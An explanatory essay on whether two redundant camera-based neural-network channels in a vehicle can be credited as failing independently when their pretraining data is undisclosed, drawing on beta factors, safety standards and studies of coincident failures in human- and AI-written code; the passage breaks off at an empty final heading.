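# Can redundant AI channels be called independent when their pretraining data is undisclosed?

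## Redundant channels, independence and pretrained backbones

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving the same job to several components, called channels, so that if one fails another can still do it. How much a second channel helps depends on how often both fail at once. The simplest calculation assumes that their failures are independent, so the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Some channels now contain neural networks, and the teams that build them usually start from a model that another company has already trained, often on unpublished images or text. A team can therefore know everything about its own work and still not know whether its channel and another learned from the same data, so it is not obvious that the two can be called independent.

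Suppose a vehicle has two forward-facing cameras. Each camera and its recognition software form a channel that can trigger the brakes on its own. Team A built one channel and team B the other. The teams collected different road footage, hired different labelling firms and started from different pretrained image models, both with undisclosed training data. The vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian only when both channels miss that pedestrian, which is a joint failure. Either channel can also brake for a plastic bag, so the vehicle has fewer misses but more false alarms than it would with one channel. The example is invented but plausible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, worked on a self-driving golf cart and suggested using two separate neural networks to make its object recognition more reliable.

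### What a second channel is worth

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) gives the usual reason for redundancy, which is that one system alone fails too often. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two camera channels misses 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians it should brake for. If the channels fail independently, both miss 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000. The pair achieves this rate without either network having to achieve it alone.

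The usual correction for shared causes is the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure. The failure rate λ then splits into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ. With β = 0.1, the two channels share one in ten of a channel's misses, which gives 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 joint miss in 10,000. The remaining misses coincide only by chance, which adds 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The joint miss rate is therefore about 100 times higher than it would be if the channels were independent. A third channel would not help much if the same causes affect it too. As Jones puts it, no amount of redundancy brings the total below the probability of a common-cause failure.

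The guess of 0.1 matches the figure Jones gives as the typical share of common causes among all failures. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimated values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's handbook had 5% to 7%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites 0.07 to 0.4 as the range for which some data exist. In the camera example, that range would put the joint miss rate between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 2,500. The field data concern valves, detectors and other hardware, so they show how large the effect can be but do not estimate it for neural networks.

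Engineers without field data can estimate β from a checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) counts 37 questions in the checklist and proposes 33 more. The combined list covers separate cables and circuit boards, different manufacturers, different sensing principles, and design groups that do not talk to each other. No question under its separation and diversity headings concerns the data a component learned from.

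Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant. A team that works hard on its channel may mostly remove the faults peculiar to that channel, which leaves the shared part unchanged and raises β. He found little hard evidence either way, but the concern fits the two cameras rather well, since each team can improve only the data it controls.

### Why separately built channels still fail together

A beta factor measures the size of the shared part, but not how it arises. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proposed a mechanism for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They imagined the population of all programs such teams might produce, and defined θ(x) as the proportion of that population that would fail on input x. θ(x) is therefore a measure of how hard x is.

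If two programs are drawn at random, independently of each other, and both are run on x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs that turn up in use, the joint failure rate is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average θ by exactly the variance of θ. The two programs therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half of the time. But because both coins face the same condition, which is the only connection between them, both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, where independence would give 0.25.

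Channels that come out of different methods need two difficulty functions, θA and θB. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model in this direction, and the variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the two channels' average miss rates, and the covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

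In a simple example, 1% of pedestrian encounters are hard, for instance because of rain at night. Each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10 in those encounters and none in the rest, so its average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, as before. Within hard encounters the two channels fail independently, so both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100, which is 1 in 10,000 over all encounters. This matches the figure from the beta factor of 0.1, even though the example requires no common part and no contact between the teams. If channel A misses a pedestrian, the encounter must be hard, so the chance that channel B also misses rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

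In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI models that produce and check software, Ghanem (2026) gives a convenient measure of this. The coincident-failure ratio is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 means independence, and in the example the ratio is 100.

Covariance between the channels need not be positive. If channel A struggled only with rain at night and channel B only with low sun, they would never miss together, and Littlewood and Miller showed that versions built by different methods can in theory do better than independence. But the million-to-one figure allows very little overlap between the channels' hard scenes. If each channel still finds 1% of encounters hard, and half of A's hard scenes are also hard for B, the joint miss rate is 1 in 20,000. If a tenth of them are, it is 1 in 100,000. It falls to 1 in 1,000,000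 only if one in a hundred of A's hard scenes is also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

Two cameras that look at the same street are unlikely to fail independently. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists distance, low light, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust among the conditions that make the visual signal ambiguous, regardless of who trained the network. If both channels miss more as scenes get harder, the covariance of their miss rates cannot be negative. Ghanem derives the same result for his pairs of models and notes that the covariance is zero only in unusual cases, such as when one channel misses equally often in every scene.

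Experiments with ordinary software support this. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 independently written versions of one program. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle reports that each version went through a million automated tests, and he quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting the independence model at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) thought that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

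Redundancy still helps. Bloomfield and colleagues interpret the software experiments as showing that a diverse pair reduces the failure rate by one or two orders of magnitude on average, which for the cameras would mean 1 joint miss in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Larger systems also improve less than they would if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated, for a distribution of difficulty they thought reasonable, that a majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, while the independence formula gives a cut of more than five orders.

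Bad light and weather can affect both camera channels regardless of pretraining, but shared pretraining can add another source of common errors. The National Academies report also traces errors to training data, including gaps, rare cases that the network learned poorly, wrong labels, and accidental correlations. For example, a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Two networks that learned from unrelated data might well have different gaps, so using a second team with its own dataset could reduce the errors they share. Less benefit can be expected if both networks learned from the same data. Ghanem writes that roles that draw on the same sources "share the prior that determines what counts as difficult". He applies this to models that build, defend and attack software, and he labels the claim that all three would fail together a hypothesis.

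### What the teams know about their data, and what they don't

A backbone is a network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of data. Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. This earlier training is called pretraining, and the collection is the pretraining corpus. For image models, much of the corpus often comes from the web, and the training task needs little human labelling. For instance, the network learns to match pictures with their captions, or to give similar outputs for two crops of the same picture. The result is an encoder, which turns similar images into similar lists of numbers but cannot yet decide when a vehicle should brake.

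To adapt a pretrained backbone to the safety task, the team needs fine-tuning, which is further training on its own data. With a frozen backbone, the team keeps the supplier's weights fixed and trains only a few added layers. These layers receive the encoder's output, not the image itself. If the encoder gives nearly the same output for a person in a dark coat and for a dark hedge, the added layers have little information to tell them apart. In full fine-tuning, the team starts from the supplier's weights and lets training change all of them. Road images can then correct an inherited weakness, provided they contain the relevant cases. If the road footage has no pedestrians on crutches, nothing in the training pushes the weights towards recognising them. The team needs experiments to find out how many of a backbone's mistakes survive either procedure.

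Further training can also introduce new errors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 of the 170,603 test sessions wrong after classifying them correctly before. Any argument about which inputs two channels both miss therefore holds only for one pair of networks, and the teams would have to check it again after each retraining.

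Safety teams keep a provenance record of where their data and weights came from and what was done to them. This record matters more for a learned component than for written code because, according to the National Academies report, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Team A's record would normally cover its own images (which cameras, roads, dates and weather), its labels (who drew the boxes around pedestrians, under what instructions, and who checked them) and its vendors. Team B has a similar record. An assessor can compare the two and confirm that they have no drives or labelling firms in common.

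The entry for the backbone lists only a name, a version, a supplier, a licence, a download date and perhaps a checksum. The checksum proves that the team has the file the supplier released, but it gives no information about the images used to train the backbone. If the training examples are the specification, a large part of each channel's specification is in a collection that nobody outside the supplier can inspect.

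Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the two programs are independent draws from the population, and two channels with related backbones are not. One can repair the formula by defining θA(x) as the miss rate on x among all the channels that team A could have fine-tuned from the backbone it downloaded, and θB(x) likewise for team B. The two rounds of fine-tuning are then separate draws, provided that neither the teams nor their road data were connected, and the covariance term includes the effect of whatever the backbones have in common. But that covariance is the one term in the formula that nobody can work out from the two teams' files.

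### Four ways to share a past

The plainest case is that both encoders come from the same weights. Two encoders with different names may be the same model, one supplier may have further trained the other's published model, or both suppliers may have started from a third model. Teams A and B would then have worked separately on top of the same base model. Ghanem lists a common base, along with a common architecture, among the factors that make two models' errors alike.

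Models with unrelated weights can also have been trained on overlapping corpora. Two suppliers who each gather pictures from the public web will probably gather many of the same ones. The overlap may consist of identical files, near-duplicates such as cropped or recompressed photographs, or only the same source websites. Ghanem treats the training corpus as something that models from different vendors typically share, so buying from two companies does not remove the overlap. He writes about code and security and offers no measurements for cameras, but the reasoning carries over because image suppliers also collect from the same web.

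Two corpora with few pictures in common may still have been shaped by the same model. Suppliers can filter a raw collection by having an existing model score each picture with its caption, then discarding the pairs that score low. If the same model filters both corpora and gives low scores to blurred figures at dusk, both lose those pictures, even if they never held the same ones. A supplier can also have a model write new captions. If those captions never mention the wheelchairs in the pictures, they don't help an encoder trained on them to tell a wheelchair from a pushchair. A supplier can also train its encoder, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and the student can pick up the teacher's confusions. Two students of one teacher may therefore share confusions even if they have no training pictures in common.

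Finally, both corpora may have the same gap because the web has it, even if the suppliers have no contact and use no common tool. The photographs people choose to take and post mostly show things in decent light near the middle of the frame. Few show a person lying on a wet road at night, seen from bumper height. Even if two suppliers published complete lists of their pictures and an auditor found no overlap, both encoders might still represent such a person poorly.

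Two channels that share pretraining may still fail on different inputs. Fine-tuning may have corrected the inherited mistakes, or team A's road footage may cover what the web data lacks while team B's does not. Ruling out all four concerns would not establish independence, however, because rain at night would still be hard for both cameras. Neither team can currently rule out any of the four, and the separate miss rates alone leave a wide range of possible joint miss rates. If channel B misses every pedestrian that channel A misses, the joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000 and the second channel adds nothing. If the channels are independent, it is 1 in 1,000,000. Estimates based on the beta factors and the software experiments fall between these two rates, but the beta factors come from valves and the experiments used hand-written programs.

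The vehicle's developer has to state a joint miss rate for the two channels in the safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. Each channel alone misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Nobody outside the suppliers can rule out that the two backbones have the same weights, overlapping corpora, a common upstream model or a common gap. What joint miss rate may the developer claim, and on what evidence?

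## The view that unknown training data rules out an independence claim

The strictest answer is that the developer may not claim independence at all. An assessor could defend it with a short argument:

1. A developer who claims that two channels fail independently has to provide the evidence.
2. Shared training data is a recognised cause of joint failures.
3. If a supplier does not disclose a pretraining corpus, nobody outside the company can rule out that it shares data with the corpus behind the other channel.
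4. The assessor therefore has to assume that the channels are dependent.

The argument does not need evidence that the two corpora overlap. Team A may have picked a backbone that has nothing in common with team B's, but the team can't claim independence because it can't show this.

Step 4 has a mild and a severe reading. On the mild reading, the developer may not multiply the two miss rates to claim 1 joint miss in 1,000,000. On the severe reading, the assessor treats every miss by one camera as a miss by both, which makes the joint miss rate 1 in 1,000. The premises support the mild reading, but they support the severe one only if no other evidence, such as a test of both channels on the same scenes, could narrow the range of possible joint miss rates.

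The mild reading also changes less than it seems to, because shared difficulties such as rain at night already make a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 hard to justify. In practice, the dispute is about partial credit, meaning how far below 1 in 1,000 the developer may claim the failure rate is.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Premise 1 is the least controversial, since vehicle engineers already work under it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Part 9 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a developer splits an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements and develops each to ASIL B, for example. The elements must be sufficiently independent, or both keep the original ASIL D. To justify the decomposition, the developer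 analyses dependent failures, which include common cause failures, where one cause affects both elements, and cascading failures, where one element's failure causes the other's.

ISO 26262 only partly fits the cameras, because it deals with malfunctions. A network that overlooks a person in a dark coat may be working exactly as trained. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) separates malfunctions from functional insufficiencies of this kind. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Decomposition is still a good precedent for where the burden of proof lies, but it was not written for two poorly trained networks.

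IEC 61508 imposes a similar duty for safety-related software in general. Its software part, quoted in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), requires the developer to analyse common causes and take "effective defensive measures" against any credible failure mechanism. Shared web pictures are surely a credible mechanism, so the vehicle's developer would have to deal with them. But the passage does not require the assessor to treat the two channels as one.

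One criterion for flight systems in the US Department of Defense's airworthiness handbook, which Ashmore and colleagues also survey, asks for a common-mode failure probability of 1 in a billion unless the buyer specifies another figure. The developer has to verify this with a fault tree and a hazard analysis. A developer with no such evidence clearly fails the criterion, whatever the true probability is.

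### Training data as a common cause

The main text for premise 2 is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report pairs redundancy with diversity and lists eight ways to achieve diversity: different teams, separate labelling rules, different problem formulations, different training data, diverse hardware, diverse sensing, diverse self-checks and different AI technology. Teams A and B can document that they used separate staff and footage for fine-tuning, but they can't do the same for pretraining.

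TR 5469 comes closest to the strict view in a passage on back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two versions of a system on the same inputs and use one to check the other's answers. This helps when nobody can label enough test data by hand. But if both versions were trained on data from the same source, the method probably cannot establish that the test data contain all the dangerous scenarios, or all reasonable variations of them. Agreement between the camera channels therefore proves little if neither backbone has learned to recognize a person lying on the road.

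How engineers treat shared requirements gives another reason to accept premise 2. Two programs that follow the same faulty requirement will share the fault, even if their programmers worked separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in guidance that Ashmore and colleagues quote, warns that several versions of a program may not fail independently if they come from the same requirements. TR 5469 and the National Academies report both treat training data as a substitute for a formal specification. If that is right, two networks with the same training data resemble two programs with the same requirements, and the regulator's warning applies to them too.

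DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, states more broadly that any process developers complete before their versions diverge remains a possible source of common errors. This fits two channels with the same weights very well, because all pretraining happens before teams A and B diverge. It fits backbones from different suppliers less well, because their histories diverged earlier and they may share only some web pictures or a filtering model. Premise 2 is therefore stronger for shared weights than for overlapping corpora, and an assessor who doesn't know whether the channels share weights or training data has to allow for both.

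TR 5469 also discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. An example that fools one network often fools networks with other architectures, and such attacks are more of a threat because pretrained models are easy to obtain. This is weaker evidence for the cameras, because no attacker is involved when they miss a pedestrian at dusk.

Other passages are less strict. TR 5469 describes a method in which engineers train several models independently so that they are unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. Knight and Leveson's results with human programmers were rather less encouraging. One worked example is close to the vehicle in this report. An automotive camera feeds a deep neural network, and the system can issue a protective stop or brake command. The example lists diversity as a desired property but leaves open what diversity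 means for deep learning and how to ensure enough of it. It suggests different architectures and different training sets. The sample analysis that follows covers only how to specify the data and the labels.

### What the standards leave to the assessor

Training data is recognised as a common cause, but none of the passages above includes a rule for assessors to apply when a supplier keeps the corpus secret. TR 5469 includes provenance in the control that developers keep over their data. It also treats training on other companies' computers as a higher risk, partly because an attacker could plant flaws there that normal tests miss. But the passage does not specify what a gap in the provenance record means for redundancy. TR 5469 is also a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

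ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific to road vehicles. It has one clause on architectural measures and another on datasets, which covers work from safety analysis and requirements to verification and maintenance. An annex gives more detail on architectural and development measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the annex's headings include architectural redundancy, transfer learning (reusing what a network learned on one task for another) and knowledge distillation (where a student network learns from a teacher). The committee considered both redundancy and inherited training, but the headings do not show that it connected the two.

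According to the published introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for ISO to prescribe in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low, so developers have to construct an assurance argument for each project. Two assessors could therefore read the same document and disagree about the same pair of backbones.

More binding text may come from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements for AI in safety-related functions, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. For now, an assessor who takes the strict view applies general duties about common causes to a case the passages above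 do not mention.

### The precedent of software of unknown pedigree

Safety engineers already have a term, software of unknown pedigree (SOUP), for components that come without adequate records of their development. A bought-in operating system or communications library is a typical example. If such a component has to go into a safety system, the developer needs some substitute for the missing records.

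IEC 61508 gives three routes for existing software. The original developers may have followed the standard, the software may be proven in use, or an assessor may examine a development process that did not follow the standard. IEC 62304, which covers medical device software, requires the manufacturer to state what the component must do and which hardware and software it needs to run, and to review the supplier's published list of known faults. Engineers can also test the component themselves and build checks around it to catch implausible outputs.

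Such software was therefore used in safety systems despite its unknown history, and a backbone can likewise be used in a channel even if its training corpus is undisclosed. Team A can test its channel on road scenes and find that it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 without knowing what the supplier trained on. So the strict view can rule out only the credit claimed for a second channel, not the use of the backbone.

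A claim of diversity needs evidence about the pair of components, but the evidence that engineers accept for SOUP in place of development records concerns one component at a time. A thousand trouble-free installations of a library can show that it seldom fails, but they don't show whether it fails on the same inputs as another library, so two libraries with excellent records could still share a weakness.

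A good operating record can be evidence that a failure is rare without showing that redundant channels would fail separately. The survey by Ashmore and colleagues describes an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously when it landed in Taipei in 2020. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other report of the problem.

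The other case is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two inertial reference systems ran identical software, which the developers had reused from Ariane 4. Both systems shut down when a number grew too large for the software to handle, the backup moments before the active unit. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but that service had not tested it on the new rocket's trajectory. Neither case involved SOUP in the strict sense, since the developers had their records. Service history did not protect redundancy in either case, so it is unlikely to do so for a backbone whose history is secret.

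The accidents involved copies of the same software, whereas teams A and B have fine-tuned different networks. The accidents are therefore a fair warning about channels that share weights, but weaker evidence about channels that share only some training images.

TR 5469 extends the practice of using trusted or verified software elements to AI. Verified software matters when the finished model runs, but not when the data is collected. A developer could use this practice to justify the library that executes a backbone, but it would not supply what is missing from the backbone's provenance record.

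### Programmers share textbooks too

The main objection to the strict view is that it would also prevent any two human programming teams from claiming diversity. Programmers read the same textbooks, attend similar courses and pick up the same habits, including bad ones. An assessor cannot rule out that two programmers learned the same mistake from the same book. Yet the standards list different teams as a form of diversity, and aircraft makers have used it for decades.

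The objection has some factual support. Ashmore and colleagues write that it is unclear how far software education reduces diversity, and they wonder whether international projects could increase it by mixing educational backgrounds and cultures. Human teams may therefore share a hidden common source in their education, and nobody has audited their syllabuses to settle the question.

Defenders of the strict view can reply that engineers discounted those claims as well. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, had two types of flight control computer with different processors. Each type had a control channel and a monitoring channel running different programs, for four programs in all. Airbus still developed the software to the most stringent civil aviation level of the time. It treated the differences between the programs as an extra precaution and did not use them to justify less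 work on any one program.

Boeing's experience was more discouraging. Each of the 777's flight computers has three computing lanes with different processors and compilers, and separate teams wrote the software. During an earlier project that led to this design, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost. Most of the dissimilarity in the 777 therefore comes from the hardware and the compilers. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that neither aircraft programme made a specific claim, quantified or not, about how well software diversity works.

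Regulators were cautious too. DO-178C says that developers usually cannot measure the degree of dissimilarity between programs, so dissimilarity normally supplements the other assurance work. In a common position revised in 2022, a group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers describe the choice of diversity methods as a matter of engineering judgement with limited support from research. The textbook objection therefore does not expose a double standard, because assessors never gave human teams the full credit it assumes.

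An assessor can also find out more about human teams than about pretrained channels. In a 2006 study that Ashmore and colleagues summarise, van der Meulen and Revilla examined more than 36,000 programs from a programming website and found that using different languages led to more diverse programs. For instance, programmers were more likely to write a certain kind of loop incorrectly in C than in Pascal. An assessor of two human teams can ask which languages, tools and requirements they used, and has at least some research on how much those differences help. The supplier has not disclosed the equivalent facts about pretraining. The assessor may therefore not know most of what a channel learned, whereas not knowing about programmers' schooling leaves only one gap in a fairly full record.

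The reply also creates a problem for the strict view, because one can discount a diversity claim without assuming that the channels always fail together. Airbus still built four programs, and Boeing still paid for three lanes. Ashmore and colleagues say that engineers should not rely on design diversity against common-mode failures, but they recommend it as one protection among several. For cases where all versions give a wrong answer and nobody notices, as when both cameras miss a pedestrian, they expect moderate benefit from diversity and significant benefit from extensive testing, though they call these ratings subjective.

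### How much dependence to assume

The aircraft precedents therefore support the mild reading of step 4. That reading is still difficult for the vehicle's developer, who may need to claim credit for diversity where Airbus did not. Each A320 program had to meet the most demanding software standard on its own. If the vehicle's target is 1 miss in 10,000, neither camera channel meets it alone, and the safety case works only if it can claim some numerical credit for the second channel.

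For hardware, engineers who lack direct evidence can estimate a beta factor, but no comparable method exists for software. The software part of IEC 61508 states, in the introduction to an annex on techniques and measures, that no algorithm for combining them will be correct for every application. An assessor has no table to justify either allowing the two cameras a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or refusing any credit for redundancy. Refusing all credit would mean assigning the channels a beta factor of 1, far above the range that Littlewood cites for hardware.

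The severe reading is also hard to reconcile with TR 5469. Where a safety argument relies on redundant networks, TR 5469 allows an analytical argument that they are free from common-cause failures. The developer would base this argument on verification and validation, and use simulation to show that such failures are absent. The passage does not require access to the training data. Read literally, its demand is very hard to meet, since no simulation of two cameras in heavy rain will show a complete absence of common causes. But the passage does allow evidence about how the finished channels behave to count, and the severe reading is correct only if that evidence is worthless.

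A developer could also avoid premise 3. Team B could train its network from scratch on footage that it recorded itself and never published, without using another model to select or label the pictures. No supplier's corpus could then contain those pictures, and the two channels could not have inherited the same weights. Team B would lose whatever the backbone had learned from its much larger collection, so its channel might well miss more pedestrians on its own. Even if its miss rate doubled to 1 in 500, the pair would perform better if both channels missed the same pedestrian less often, which the developer could establish only by measuring the joint miss rate.

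## The view that joint failures should be measured instead

If the developer has to measure the joint miss rate anyway, the origin of the two backbones may not matter. Shared training data matters only because it can raise that rate, and an engineer who knows the rate doesn't need to know what caused it.

Ghanem defends this position for software. He treats independence as a property of a pair, since the same checker may be independent of one code-writing model and closely correlated with another. He also objects to relying on organisational separation, the usual substitute for measuring independence. Under IEEE 1012, a verification standard, the organisation checking a system should be technically, managerially and financially separate from the one that built it, but two organisations can now meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

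Shared ancestry can be a misleading guide to whether channels fail together, since unrelated channels can have joint failures and fine-tuning can make related ones differ. Even if both suppliers published their corpora and an auditor found that 30% of the pictures were the same, the developer would have no formula for turning that figure into a joint miss rate.

### The coincident-failure ratio for two cameras

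Ghanem devised the coincident-failure ratio for a model that writes code and another that checks it, so a joint failure is flawed code that gets past the checker. If the two models failed independently, the expected joint failure rate would be the writer's flaw rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on flaws from other sources. The miss rate has to come from other sources because anything the two models share already affects how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws.

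Two cameras are simpler, because both look at the same scene and can make the same mistake. The developer runs both channels on N labelled frames and counts the misses:

coincident-failure ratio = (N × joint misses) / (A's misses × B's misses)

Suppose the developer collects 100,000 frames, each showing a different pedestrian, and includes a larger share of difficult scenes than ordinary driving would. Each channel misses the pedestrian in 1,000 frames, or 1 in 100. If the channels were independent, both would miss the pedestrian in 100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 10 frames. The developer finds 200 frames that both miss, so the ratio of actual to expected joint misses is 20.

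| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A detects | 98,200 | 800 |
| A misses | 800 | 200 |

Channel B misses 1% of all frames but 20% of the frames that A missed. The second camera therefore cuts the number of missed pedestrians by a factor of 5, where independence would give a factor of 100. The developer needs labels to find this out, because the cameras agree on the 200 frames where both missed a pedestrian, so a log of their disagreements would contain none of those frames.

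The ratio also depends on the mix of scenes in the test set. In the earlier example, all the misses came from the 1% of encounters that were hard, and the ratio was 100. For the same two channels, the ratio falls to 10 if 10% of the test encounters are hard, and to 1 if all of them are. A developer could therefore make two cameras look independent by testing them only in hard conditions, such as rain at night.

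Ghanem asks for a separate ratio for each class of fault, with confidence intervals. For the cameras, it would be safer to report the joint miss rate for each type of scene and weight each rate by how common that type is on the road. In the example, this gives 1 joint miss in 10,000 whatever the test set contained. Ghanem also wants a new measurement whenever either model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes. He leaves the choice of an acceptable ratio to the person responsible for the system.

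### Why raw agreement misleads

Two accurate channels will often give the same answer because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of dependence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

The two cameras agree on 98.40% of the frames: the 98,200 that both get right and the 200 that both get wrong. If they had never missed the same pedestrian, they would still agree on 98.00%. Raw agreement therefore hardly distinguishes a pair that never fails together, which is better than independent, from one that fails together 20 times as often as independent cameras would.

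Goel and colleagues start from an existing correction called error consistency, which other researchers designed in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both channels are right plus the probability that both are wrong, assuming independence. For the cameras this is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%, so k is 0.38/1.98, or about 0.19. A value of 0 means independence, and two channels that miss exactly the same frames score 1.

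For two channels with the same low miss rate, k is almost equal to the beta factor. An assessor who has no table of beta factors for neural networks could therefore estimate a beta factor from the four counts above. Like the ratio, the estimate would hold only for the scenes in the test.

Goel and colleagues extend the correction to multiple-choice questions and call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, whereas error consistency uses only the top choice. A camera channel that either detects a pedestrian or doesn't can miss in only one way, and for such yes-or-no answers without probabilities, CAPA reduces to the formula for k.

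### Separate origins and common mistakes

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that programs written by developers at different universities can still fail on the same inputs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests, and in the million tests that followed, 6 never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

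The programs came from two universities, but in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry and rule out the specification as the cause. Some proponents of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

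In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code on their own. They used the same specification and combined 5 agent systems, 23 models and 3 programming languages into 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many versions made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

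Using different agent systems reduced shared failures only a little. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs from different systems in which both versions had failed at least once. In 87 of them (55%), both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. However, 6 of those 52 same-system pairs showed no positive correlation in their failures.

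Averages like these hide how much pairs vary. In Knight and Leveson's data, version 8 from Virginia failed 323 times, and version 20 from Irvine failed on all of those tests. Less than one joint failure would be expected if the two were independent, and the ratio of actual to expected joint failures is above 1,000. Version 6 from Virginia and version 22 from Irvine failed together 15 times, where 11 would be expected, a ratio of about 1.4. Both pairs were equally separate in authorship, with one student from each university. This is probably the best argument for measuring, because the pairs could not have been distinguished from any record of who wrote the programs.

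### How much a different vendor helps

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of redundancy remains when failures are correlated. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and simulated majority votes among the rest. They then calculated the ratio of the reliability gain from voting to the gain that independent failures would have given.

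When the programs came from more than one model, votes among three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and votes among five achieved 0.44. When they all came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. In votes of three, all 12 models did better with partners than with more copies of themselves. But the choice of partner mattered greatly. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in votes of three and 0.69 in votes of five, while one pairing of weak models did worse in votes of five than its programs did alone.

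A buyer who checked only that two models had different makers would have accepted both pairings. Either camera can trigger the brakes, so adding a poor second channel cannot increase the number of missed pedestrians, whereas two wrong programs can outvote a right one.

Ron and colleagues are more optimistic about voting. They formed every possible group of three from their 48 versions, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents.

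Much of that success, though, comes from the 27 of the 48 versions that never failed in the million tests. Any group with at least two of them has a correct majority on every test, and such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. Only about 22% of the groups with at most one of these versions had no failures. That 22% is more relevant to the vehicle, because neither camera channel is perfect.

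### Accurate models err alike

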